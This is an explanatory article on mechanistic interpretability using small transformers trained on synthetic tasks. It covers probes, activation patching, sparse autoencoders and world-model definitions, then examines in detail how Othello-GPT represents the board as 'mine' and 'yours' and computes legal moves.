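# Small transformers trained on games, modular arithmetic and formal languages as test cases for interpretability

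## What a small transformer trained on a known task is, and why researchers open one up

A toy model is a small neural network that researchers train from scratch on one artificial task with fully specified rules, so that they can work out how the network does it. Example tasks include predicting a legal next move in a board game, adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a prime, and correctly closing a string of brackets. Most of the networks studied this way are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, with only a few layers. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks.

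Interpretability researchers mainly want to understand large language models, which are hard to analyse. Training starts with random values for billions or trillions of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and repeatedly changes them to make the right next word a little more likely, so nobody chooses their final values. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compared the process to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works. A small network trained on a known task lets researchers practise their methods and check whether they give right answers. Researchers dispute how far the findings carry over to networks trained on text.

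### From tokens to scores

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words in a language model and moves in a game model. The embedding, a table learned in training, turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position, and every later layer reads from the stream and adds to it.

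Each layer makes two additions to *h*, the vectors at all positions. It first computes *h*′ = *h* + Attn(*h*), then *h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′).

Attn is attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head computes three small vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. For each position, it compares the query with the keys, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the stream. In a model that predicts the next token, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The MLP, the feed-forward part, works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The MLP then adds a weighted combination of the results to the stream. After the last layer, another learned table converts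 the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities.

Because the layers only ever add, the final vector equals the original embedding plus everything that the heads and MLPs wrote along the way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this as central to the whole enterprise, since it lets a researcher ask how much each component contributed to a given score. (They leave out a normalisation step, which mostly rescales the sum.)

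In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code, forcing nearly all the weights to zero so that few enough connections remained for a person to trace. One test task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head takes its key from the first neuron and its value from the second. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening quote, copies its type forward and raises the logit of the matching mark. Researchers call the parts and connections that carry out such a mechanism a circuit, and this one has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

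### Reading a network and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact off a network's activations, the numbers its parts produce when it processes an input. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations at one layer, label each input with the fact in question, and fit the classifier. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can combine them in more complicated ways, so a strong enough one can compute the fact even if the activations contain only the information needed to derive it. One safeguard, from 2019, is the control task, in which researchers give the inputs random labels, train the same probe on those, and see how much better it does on the real ones. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2025 result that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even an untrained,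 random network to whatever algorithm the researcher had in mind.

A linear probe that passes the control still shows only that the information is present in the activations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough apparatus, somebody might recover the word from the ripples, but that is no reason to think that the pond represents the word. Similarly, if half of a network's activations encode a fact and the later layers use only the other half, the probe succeeds even though the fact plays no part in the output. This objection is old by the field's standards, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) had already critically reviewed the method's shortcomings.

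To learn whether a network uses a fact, researchers have to intervene, which means altering activations partway through the computation and comparing the output with that of an untouched run. In activation patching, for instance, they run a language model on "The capital of France is", save the activations, run it again on the same sentence about Germany, and paste in the saved activations of one component. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carries information that the model uses. A probe allows a more precise intervention because it supplies a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can erase whatever lies along that direction, or push the activations along it until the probe's output changes to a different fact. With a game model, this amounts to editing the model's internal board partway through and checking whether the predicted moves become legal for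 the edited position. This is a demanding test because the rules determine exactly which moves are legal.

An ablation removes a component or freezes it at its average value. Gao and colleagues froze every part of their network outside the small circuits, and performance on the tasks held up. When they ablated the circuits instead and left the rest running, performance collapsed. When ablating a component has no effect, the result is much weaker evidence about its role, because language models often contain several groups of components that do the same job, and other parts sometimes take over the function of a part that researchers switch off.

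All these methods require researchers to suspect in advance what they will find. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to remove that requirement. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector *h* as a sum of a few of them, *h* ≈ *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the dictionary entries and *z* is a list of coefficients, nearly all zero. In the standard version, training penalises reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients. SAEs are motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Single neurons would then respond to several unrelated things, so researchers could not understand the network by reading one neuron at a time. They hope that each dictionary entry will instead mean one thing. In practice, entries duplicate one another, the dictionary varies with the random starting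 point, and, according to Barez and colleagues, 10 to 50 per cent of a poorly tuned dictionary may never be used. Nobody has the correct list of concepts to check a language model's dictionary against, but for a board game there is at least an obvious candidate.

### Three things called ground truth

Researchers often say that toy tasks come with "known ground truth". This can mean the rules that generated the data, or the correct answer for a given input and any hidden facts behind it, such as who holds each square of a game board after twenty moves. It can also mean the network's mechanism, the steps by which it gets from input to output. Whoever builds a synthetic task knows the rules and answers from the start, but still has to discover the mechanism. The rules don't determine it, because many procedures produce the same answers.

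Another circuit from Gao and colleagues shows the gap between a task's rule and what a network learns. Their network had to decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on how deeply the list is nested. The rule is to count the open brackets. In the network, as the researchers reconstructed it, an attention head instead averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. Because the average shrinks as the text grows, the researchers predicted that long lists would fool the network. Long lists did fool it, along with ordinary dense models of similar ability.

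Even when a network is very small, knowing its task and a good way to do it is not always enough to understand how the network does it. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, includes a family of recurrent networks that must find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are simpler than transformers and take in one number at a time. ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters, but they have not yet managed this for one with 432. They worked out what five of its sixteen hidden neurons compute, roughly a set of running maxima that leave out particular recent inputs. They also built a larger network by hand on the same principle, which scores 99% against the trained network's 95.3%, but they could not match most of the trained neurons to the ones in their design. ARC's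 standard is strict, since an explanation must yield an estimate of the network's accuracy, from its weights, that competes with testing the network on random samples. More networks would count as understood under a looser standard.

Networks built with Tracr are an exception. Tracr compiles human-written code directly into transformer weights, so its users know the mechanism in advance. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) builds on Tracr to provide a set of more realistic test networks. Compiled networks are not produced by training, however, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings from them may not hold for naturally trained ones.

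A program that implements the task's rules can generate as much data as researchers need, including situations that would rarely arise by chance. It can also label the task's hidden state exactly, whereas a study of sentiment in product reviews has to rely on human judges. Retraining a small model takes little compute, so a researcher can change one factor, hold the rest fixed and repeat the run from many random starting points. Barez and colleagues note that controlled changes to the training data are rare at realistic scale because of their cost. A patient researcher can also look at every neuron in a network that has only a few hundred.

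### What counts as a world model

Exact labels for the hidden state have made toy models the natural place to argue about world models. In the representational sense, a network has a world model if somebody can reconstruct the state of the process behind the data from its internal activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make this exact. Let *w* be the state of the world (a game in progress), α(*w*) the part of it that the network receives (the list of moves), and *f*₁ the network's layers up to the point of interest. The activations there contain a world model if a readout *g* exists such that

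*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*),

where φ sends the full world to some simplified state, such as the board. Both *g* and φ must come from a class of simple functions that the researcher fixes beforehand. Without that restriction the definition is empty, because some function or other will always fit. In practice *g* is usually linear, which makes it a linear probe.

To exclude trivial cases, Li and colleagues add conditions. The world model is "learned" only if no equally simple readout can extract the same state from the raw input. Word co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear map of some facts about the world, so we may learn little about a language model from finding such a map inside it. The world model is "emergent" only if no equally simple readout can extract the state from the output, as one could if the task were to report the state. It is "causal" if some aspect of the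 output depends on it in the way one would predict from the state, and "causally complete" if the state alone determines the output. Li and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will find a complete world model in ChatGPT, but they think it may be possible for synthetic tasks and point to modular addition.

Li and colleagues' definition of a world model is deliberately weak, because it doesn't require the network to be able to simulate what an action would do. It also concerns the network's internals and ignores its accuracy. A lookup table from move sequences to boards would predict every tic-tac-toe position correctly, but Li and colleagues see no use in calling it a model of the game. Some other researchers define the term by behaviour and would count a system as having a world model based on its answers.

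### The worry

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, notes that findings from toy models may not apply to large networks. This concern is hard to test when stated so broadly, and becomes more useful when we specify which features of a toy set-up might make a learned mechanism tidier than those in a model trained on varied text. Four features are plausible candidates.

One reason these networks can look tidy inside is that each has a single task. A language model has to fit thousands of skills into the same weights, and a component that serves many of them will look messy to someone studying only one. The nature of the task may matter as well. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) examined models already trained on text and found compact circuits for algorithmic tasks and more spread-out ones for natural-language tasks, though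 it presents this only as tentative guidance. If this holds up, some of the tidiness comes from the task itself, whatever network performs it, and arithmetic is a poor guide to how a model handles a paragraph. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) similarly criticizes many synthetic datasets for being flat or merely sequential, without the nested structure of language.

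Training data can also cover much more of a small task than of natural language. Addition modulo 31 has 961 possible questions, and an experimenter can train on more than half of them, while no text corpus contains nearly that share of possible sentences. Training on most of the cases, with no exceptions to the rule, encourages a network to learn one exact procedure much more than training on text does.

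Regularisation is any pressure in training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The usual kind is weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero. There is fairly direct evidence that such pressures affect how easy a model is to interpret. In *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), weight decay and added noise gave an image classifier visibly cleaner internal features at the same performance. Gao and colleagues' much harsher constraint on weights made circuits about sixteen times smaller than those in dense models of equal loss, even though the training data was real Python code. It also made the models very inefficient to train and run.

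The last possible explanation is spare capacity. A network with at least as many dimensions as concepts can give each concept its own neuron, so it need not crowd several concepts into one, the problem SAEs are meant to undo. But Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration that neurons can have several meanings even in networks with spare capacity.

The training recipe can change how many neurons a researcher has to interpret without changing the algorithm the network learns. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained a plain feed-forward network on modular addition, with 256 neurons in its first hidden layer. Under a common recipe with weight decay, the layer effectively used only about 154 neurons, by a measure based on the strength of each neuron's outgoing weights, and some 84 were nearly idle. When the researchers rescaled the learning signal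 to be the same size for every neuron in the layer, the effective number rose to 254. With 2,048 neurons in the layer, it rose from 332 to 2,046. All these networks still computed the sum by the same method, using sines and cosines, and test accuracy in the 256-neuron networks differed by only about two percentage points. The paper reports the same redistribution across neurons in a transformer with a wide MLP.

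So "tidy" needs a qualifier, above all whether it describes a representation or a computation. A representation is tidy when a simple readout recovers the state of the world from the activations. A computation is tidy when a short description covers how the network builds that representation and gets from it to an answer. A network might store a game board so neatly that a weighted sum of activations recovers every square, and still fill in each square and choose each move by hundreds of heuristics, local rules that are each only partly reliable but together give the right answer most of the time. Even an accurate probe of the board would not reveal those heuristics. Li and colleagues write that the best-known Othello network has an internal board, and that later investigations indicate its predictions also rest on a variety of "brittle heuristics".

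## Othello: finding the board inside a model that saw only moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. It starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps an unbroken line of one or more enemy discs, along a row, column or diagonal, between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. All the trapped discs then flip to that colour. A player with no such move misses a turn. The game ends when neither side can move, after at most 60 moves, and whoever has more discs wins.

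Someone who hears only the squares played in an Othello game, in order, can easily tell which squares are still empty, because discs never leave the board. Working out the colours is much harder, because one move can flip discs in up to eight directions, some of them far from the new disc, and the same disc may flip many times in a game. In general, the listener has to replay the game to know each disc's colour, and needs the colours to tell which moves are legal.

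Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, put a small transformer in the listener's position. They wanted to know whether a network that only predicts sequences memorises surface statistics or builds an internal model of the process behind them, a question that researchers were disputing for language models. (Three of the six authors, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later wrote the 2025 definition of a world model given above.)

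### Legal moves without the rules

Their network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers with eight attention heads each, a 512-dimensional residual stream and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which players can place a disc. The network receives only a list of these tokens, which does not give the colour of a disc or mark a missed turn. The input also does not indicate that B4 and C4 are neighbours, since every token starts out as a random vector.

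Li and colleagues trained one version on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million artificial games of random legal moves. Every legal move in the artificial games was equally likely, so the second version predicts best when it gives all legal moves the same probability, whether they are good or bad, and gives illegal moves none.

On games held out from training, the highest-scoring move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games and 5.17% of the time for the championship version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which cut away a quarter of the game tree. A new network trained on 20 million of the remaining games picked an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on unseen test sequences. Some of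 the boards in these tests may have come up in training, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. But the network receives only the moves, so to benefit from this it would have had to work out that two different sequences led to the same position.

Checking only whether the top prediction is legal is a lenient test, since the model needs to find just one legal move per position. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had the network play both sides of 1,000 games, drawing each move at random from its predicted probabilities. Every move was legal in 885 of these games, which works out to roughly one illegal move in 500. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) found that the top prediction was legal less often after a missed turn, in 98.67% of positions compared with 99.94% overall.

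### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues looked for a board inside the network by training probes on the activations after each layer to classify every square as black, white or empty. On the network trained on random games, linear probes had an error of at least 20% at every layer, compared with 27 to 29% on an untrained network. The error of nonlinear probes with one hidden layer fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, but stayed at about 26% on the untrained network. The extra power of the nonlinear probes was therefore not enough to reconstruct the board from the traces of the moves that an untrained network preserves. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network had an internal board, in a form that was nonlinear "in an essential way".

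They then edited that board. Take a partial game, let *B* be the board that the probe reads off the activation vector *x*, and let *B*′ be the same board with one square changed, say from white to black. Training normally uses gradients to adjust a network's weights. Here the researchers froze all the weights, the probe's included, and used the gradient to adjust the activations:

*x* ← *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*,

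where *p*(*x*) is the probe's reading, *L* measures how far it is from *B*′, and α sets the size of the step. A few such steps make the probe read *B*′. They changed only the vector at the latest move. They started after the fourth layer and repeated the edit after every later one, because attention keeps bringing in information from earlier positions, where the old board remains.

If the network uses this board, its predictions should now fit *B*′. Li and colleagues took the network's top *N* predictions, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 test cases, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorized answers can't explain this second result,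 because no game in the training data could have produced those boards.

The same edits show which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues changed the network's internal representation of each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy from the human players.

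### Mine and yours

Neel Nanda corrected part of this account in a 2023 post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, reporting that the network does represent the board linearly, but with different labels from those the original probes used. Nanda distrusted the original method because gradient descent through a nonlinear probe is powerful enough to mislead, and expected simpler tools to work once the network's internals were really understood. Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the representation was itself nonlinear.

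The clue was a group of neurons that seemed to change their meaning with every move. On odd moves, one neuron in layer 5 responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2. On even moves, it responded to the same pattern with the colours swapped. That makes sense if the network labels each disc "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. Swapping the colour of every disc turns Black's legal moves into White's, so a network that labels discs this way needs only one set of rules for both players.

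To see why this coding defeats a linear probe for black and white, let *t* be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is, and let *r* be +1 for a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc.

| Player to move | Whose disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black (*t* = +1) | mine (*r* = +1) | black |
| Black (*t* = +1) | yours (*r* = −1) | white |
| White (*t* = −1) | mine (*r* = +1) | white |
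| White (*t* = −1) | yours (*r* = −1) | black |

The colour is the exclusive-or of the other two facts, so changing either one alone changes the colour, and changing both leaves it the same. A linear probe computes a score *at* + *br* + *c*, with learned weights *a*, *b* and *c*, and should give a positive score for black and a negative one for white. The two black rows have opposite signs for both *t* and *r*, so their scores add up to 2*c*, which must be positive. The two white rows also add up to 2*c*, which must be negative, so no choice of weights works. A probe with a hidden layer can compute an exclusive-or, and Nanda guessed that the nonlinear probe had learned to read the two facts and combine them. If so, the network computed "mine" and "yours", and the probe computed the colour from the two facts.

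The argument also makes a prediction. If we look only at odd moves, *t* (almost) never changes, and a linear probe for colour should work. Nanda trained probes on odd moves alone and on even moves alone, and they were nearly perfect. They also transferred reasonably well to the other half of the moves once Nanda reversed their output. (The "almost" is there because a missed turn breaks the link between odd moves and Black.)

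Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then tested the idea systematically on the original network. Linear probes for black, white and empty reached at most about 75% accuracy at any layer. About 46% of the squares in random games are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 73%. With the labels mine, yours and empty, linear probes reached 91% after the first layer, 99% at layer 4 (counting from zero) and 99.6% at best, slightly above the 98.7% of the best nonlinear probe for colours.

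Editing the board also became simpler. To change a disc from yours to mine, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square, multiplied by a constant, to the residual stream at every layer. The model then made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an edit and 0.12 with the gradient method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 errors without an edit to 0.02.

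So the claim that the network represents the board and uses it held up, but not the claim that this representation is nonlinear. Whether Othello-GPT meets the 2025 definition depends on φ, the chosen description of the board. With linear readouts, it fails if φ labels discs as black or white and passes if φ labels them as mine or yours. Researchers can miss a state that is there if they look only for the one that seems natural to them.

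Nanda and colleagues also traced some of the computation. The first attention layer determines which squares are empty. Its heads copy a "played" signal from each past move, and a probe classified empty squares with 98.9% accuracy immediately after this layer. Some heads attend only to the current player's past moves and others only to the opponent's. Other directions mark the discs that the latest move flipped, and subtracting such a direction made the network's predictions fit a board without that flip fairly well (0.49 errors against 1.69). But from about move 30, the network often computed the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Edits to the board still worked in these late positions, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so Nanda and colleagues suspected that several circuits contribute to the same prediction.

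### How much of the score comes from the moves themselves

The random-network baseline is not enough to interpret a good probe score, because part of the board can be inferred from the list of moves without applying the rules of Othello. A square that a player has used is occupied, and often it still has the colour of whoever placed the disc. Garg measured how accurately a classifier could predict the board from such information without simulating flips. He took eight positions from each of 1,000 random games and gave the classifier increasingly detailed summaries of the moves. Given only the move number and the location of the square, it was right 62% of the time. Adding whether the square was among the last four moves, who played it and how far it was from the latest move raised this to 66%. Adding who placed a disc there, if anyone, and how long ago raised it to 80%. That last summary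 describes the board as it would be if no disc ever flipped.

Garg used this no-flip score as a baseline. Because the moves determine the board, perfect accuracy is possible in principle, so the useful measure is how much of the gap between the baseline and 100% a probe closes.

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | No-flip floor | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | linear | 74% | 80% | −30% (below the floor) |
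| Black, white, empty | nonlinear | 89% | 80% | 45% |
| Mine, yours, empty | linear | 99% | 81% | 92% |

The linear black/white probe is less accurate than a classifier that ignores flips, so its accuracy is no evidence of a board. The linear mine/yours probe recovers nearly everything that flips contribute, which is the strongest support for the world-model claim from probing alone. This result also meets the 2025 definition's condition that a world model be "learned", at least for this way of describing the input, because an equally simple linear readout of the no-flip summary of the input reaches only 80% accuracy.

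The 45% for the nonlinear probe is probably too low. Garg's probes had only about 4,700 training positions per square, fewer than in the original work, where the error was 1.7%. Against the same baseline, the original probe would close about nine tenths of the gap to perfect accuracy. The 45% could also be too high, because a baseline that guessed flips with a few crude rules would score above 80%, and every probe would then close a smaller share of the gap.

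Cao and colleagues isolated the flips more directly. In each of 1,000 positions, they compared a legal move that flips exactly one disc with another legal move by the same player that leaves that disc alone. The earlier moves are identical, so a summary of them would be the same in both cases. The probe's scores for the disc differed by about 14 logits between the two moves, a very large difference for a classifier.

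The board probes consist of 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these are 192 separate facts. Their probe gives each square *s* a vector *r*ₛ and each state *c* a vector *f*꜀, and scores the claim that square *s* is in state *c* as

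*r*ₛᵀ *B* *f*꜀,

where *B* is a matrix that the probe computes linearly from the activations. The same three state vectors serve for the whole board. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, the probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, against 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. Of the two numbers for each state, one essentially separates empty from occupied, and the other mine from yours. Swapping one state vector for another inside *B*, for one square or several at once, again changed the network's predictions with almost no errors. The compression is mild, though. With 64 numbers per square, a probe of this shape can reproduce any ordinary linear probe, so the evidence for shared structure has to come from the smaller versions and from the layout of the learned square vectors, which roughly follows the rows and columns of the board.

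### Other networks

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks with between one and eight layers. Even a network with one layer and one head chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe recovered the mine/yours board from it about as well as from the first layer of a deep network (around 91%). But the one-layer network did not use this board. When the researchers altered its activations after one candidate move to match the board that would follow a different move, its predictions did not become those for the other move. In the same test, a network with four layers and one head behaved much like the full-sized one.

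The one-layer result is less surprising than it sounds, because only the conversion to logits follows that layer, and working out legal moves from a board takes more computation. Still, it is an example of information that a probe can read but the network does not use. Similarly, edits to the full-sized network worked in the middle layers but had no effect in the last two, where the probes were most accurate. Hazineh and colleagues averaged over only 50 games and edited one layer at a time, so these comparisons are rough.

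In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to more architectures, training seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on Othello moves both from scratch and after pretraining on text. When trained on all the random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rose to between 3 and 6% when the models predicted two moves in a row. Pretraining on text mostly made the models slower to learn the game.

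Yuan and Søgaard presented their analysis of the models' internals as stronger evidence than probing. They took the final-layer activations of two models on the same games, found the linear map that best carries one set onto the other, and measured the similarity of the results, which ranged from 69 to 97%. The models evidently organise games in related ways, but the analysis compares them only with each other, not with the true board. Two models could agree about the sequence of moves without either tracking the discs. The compared models had also trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, models trained on that much data still chose illegal moves 27 to 38% of the time. The result supports the idea that different architectures converge, but adds little evidence that they represent the board.

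### Two sets of rules in one network

To see how one network copes with processes that conflict, as a language model must, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks of the same size on two Othello-like games together. In their framework, a game consists of a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal, and a rule for how a move changes the board. They used ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, and three variants:

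- NoMidFlip has the same start and the same legal-move rule, but only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line flip.
- DelFlank starts with the discs spread out. A move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs, and trapped discs vanish from the board.
- Iago is Classic with the names of the squares scrambled, so the game is identical but the tokens mean something else.

Each mixed network trained on 40 million games, half from each of two games. All the networks came close to the ideal predictions, scoring above 0.98 on a scale where 1 means matching the true probabilities and 0 means guessing uniformly.

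Linear probes read the mine/yours/empty board for every game. To test whether the network uses one representation of the board across games or separate ones, Chawla and colleagues compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between Classic and NoMidFlip directions was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. Between Classic and DelFlank directions it was about 0.67. Despite this difference, adding the Classic probe's vector for a square during a DelFlank game changed the predictions almost as reliably as adding the DelFlank probe's own vector.

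The raw similarity between Classic and Iago was 0.03, no better than chance. Chawla and colleagues then looked for a single rotation per layer that would map all the Classic directions onto the Iago directions, and after the rotation the similarity was 0.98. Fitting a rotation raises the similarity even for unrelated directions, because 192 vectors in 512 dimensions leave plenty of freedom in choosing the rotation, but for random directions the best rotation reaches only 0.68.

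They also tested the rotation on the running network. They estimated one rotation of the entire activation space from paired games and used it for all layers. They then fed the network Classic moves, rotated its activations at one layer, and found that it predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, its predictions of those moves were confidently wrong, with a score of −2.9. The rotation worked at each of the first seven layers. At the eighth, predictions got worse as the game went on, since no layers remain to process the rotated activations.

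Chawla and colleagues describe this as a shared representation that does not depend on the names of the squares. The shape is shared, but the directions for the Classic and Iago boards have a similarity of 0.03, which makes them almost perpendicular. The network therefore seems to hold these boards as two copies of one arrangement in different parts of its activation space. For Classic and NoMidFlip, it reuses the same directions.

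The sharing creates a puzzle for openings that are legal under both Classic and NoMidFlip. Such a sequence can lead to two different boards with different legal moves, and the network cannot know which game it is in. The best prediction for the next move *x* after a sequence *s* is then a weighted mixture,

*P*(*x* | *s*) = Σ *P*(*g* | *s*) · [*x* is legal in *g*] / *n*(*s*, *g*),

where the sum runs over the two games *g*, the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and *n*(*s*, *g*) is the number of legal moves in that game. The weights *P*(*g* | *s*) depend on how many options each game offered along the way. If a player had eight legal moves under Classic and ten under NoMidFlip, the move actually made had a probability of one in eight under Classic and one in ten under NoMidFlip, so it counts slightly in favour of Classic.

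The network represents both games with a mostly shared board and a small extra signal. The probe directions for a square differ between the two games roughly in proportion to how often the games disagree about that square, and by the last layer the rate of disagreement explains 95% of the variation. From layer 5 on, a probe can read the probability of each game with about 90% accuracy, while in earlier layers it does no better than a probe that sees only the moves. Chawla and colleagues found that the MLP in layer 4 writes the signal, almost entirely on the squares where the two boards differ. The signal then passes through one attention head in layer 5 and the MLP in that layer. Removing that head reduced the signal about ten times as much as removing the next most important head in the layer.

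Pushing the activations along this path changed which rules the predictions followed, before any move had revealed which game was being played. Among moves that are legal in only one of the two games, Classic moves initially had 48% of the probability. Steering towards NoMidFlip cut this to 1%, while steering towards Classic raised it only to 68%. Steering the next most important head in the same way had no effect. With the path disabled, the network still gave 96% of its probability to valid moves, but the probability of moves that are legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%. A test that checked only whether moves were legal could easily have missed this circuit.

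The network behaved differently when trained on Classic and DelFlank. Move sequences that are legal in both games are common in the first few moves and then almost disappear. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, the researchers expect about 19,500 to be ambiguous at move 5, 19 at move 10 and at most one after move 12. On long ambiguous sequences, which the network had practically never seen, a probe read the Classic board with 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Steering had no effect at layer 5, but at layers 2 and 3 it shifted the predictions towards DelFlank's rules and raised the probe's accuracy on the DelFlank board to about 77%. Chawla and colleagues infer that the network settles on one game early when the other is very unlikely, and represents both when both remain plausible. They trained each network only once, always on equal mixtures of two games, so it is unclear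 how general this pattern is.

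## Othello: how the model works out the board, and whether it relies on it

Othello-GPT's predictions match the board that probes find in its activations, and they change accordingly when researchers edit that board. These results don't show how the network's eight layers work out the colours of the discs from a list of moves, or the legal moves from the colours. In an interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin and colleagues (2024) concluded that the network most likely does both with a large number of independent local rules, many of which are right only most of the time. They could not rule out that it also uses a single compact procedure.

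### A neuron that is sometimes wrong

Their worked example concerns the square A4. Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns here, so B4, C4 and D4 lie directly below it. A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, starts from the sixth move of one game. After layer 0, the probe gives C4 about equal probability of being "mine" or "yours". After layer 1, it correctly gives "yours".

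Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so one can measure how far each pushes the stream along the probe's "C4 is mine" direction. In layer 1, the attention heads pushed it 0.19 towards "mine" and the MLP pushed it 0.77 towards "yours". One of that MLP's 2,048 neurons, number 421, supplied about 37% of the change. When it fires, it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". About 60% of its activation traces back to the move on A4, partly through the token's embedding and partly through a layer-0 neuron that fires when a player has just taken that square.

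The neuron therefore marks B4, C4 and D4 as yours if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This makes sense because whoever played A4 is the opponent of the player about to move, and so owns any discs that the move flipped. But a disc on A4 may instead trap discs along row A or a diagonal and leave column 4 unchanged. In six of the 50 games checked, B4 or C4 was still empty when a player took A4, and the neuron did not fire. In seven others, B4 or C4 belonged to the player about to move, and the neuron fired anyway. The probe's reading in those seven was wrong or undecided for at least one layer, but it was right by layer 4.

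The author also traced why neuron 421 stays off when B4 is empty. Three attention heads in layer 0 pass on the information that B4 has been played. Without that signal, another layer-0 neuron fires and suppresses neuron 421.

All of this explains only 20 to 25% of the change in the reading of C4 at that one move. Two other neurons, which also push several discs below A4 towards "yours", account for another 30% of what the MLP contributed. The note conjectures that the network fills in its whole board by adding up many rules like this one.

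### Legal moves, pattern by pattern

The step from the board to the legal moves is easier to check, because anyone can list the cases. Each case is a pattern made up of an empty square, a line of enemy discs and one of the player's own discs at the far end. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 of them. A short recipe produces that number: start from each of the 64 squares, go in each of the eight directions, and count how many discs the line could trap before it runs off the board. (Nobody can play on the four centre squares, so 76 of these patterns never matter.)

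Lin and colleagues then tested each MLP neuron as a detector of the patterns present in 60,000 positions. They used the F1 score, which combines how often the patterns are present when the neuron fires with how often the neuron fires when they are present. A perfect score is 1. They found that 610 neurons scored above 0.99 for a group of patterns that all made the same square legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 alone covered 75.2% of the patterns. With a threshold of 0.9 and no restriction to a single square, the coverage was 90.6%, which is close to the maximum if only 93% of the patterns concern playable squares.

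The patterns in this half of the computation are the legal-move rule of Othello written out case by case, so "heuristics" is a poor name for them. The network checks them all at once with many neurons, whereas a conventional program would check them in a loop.

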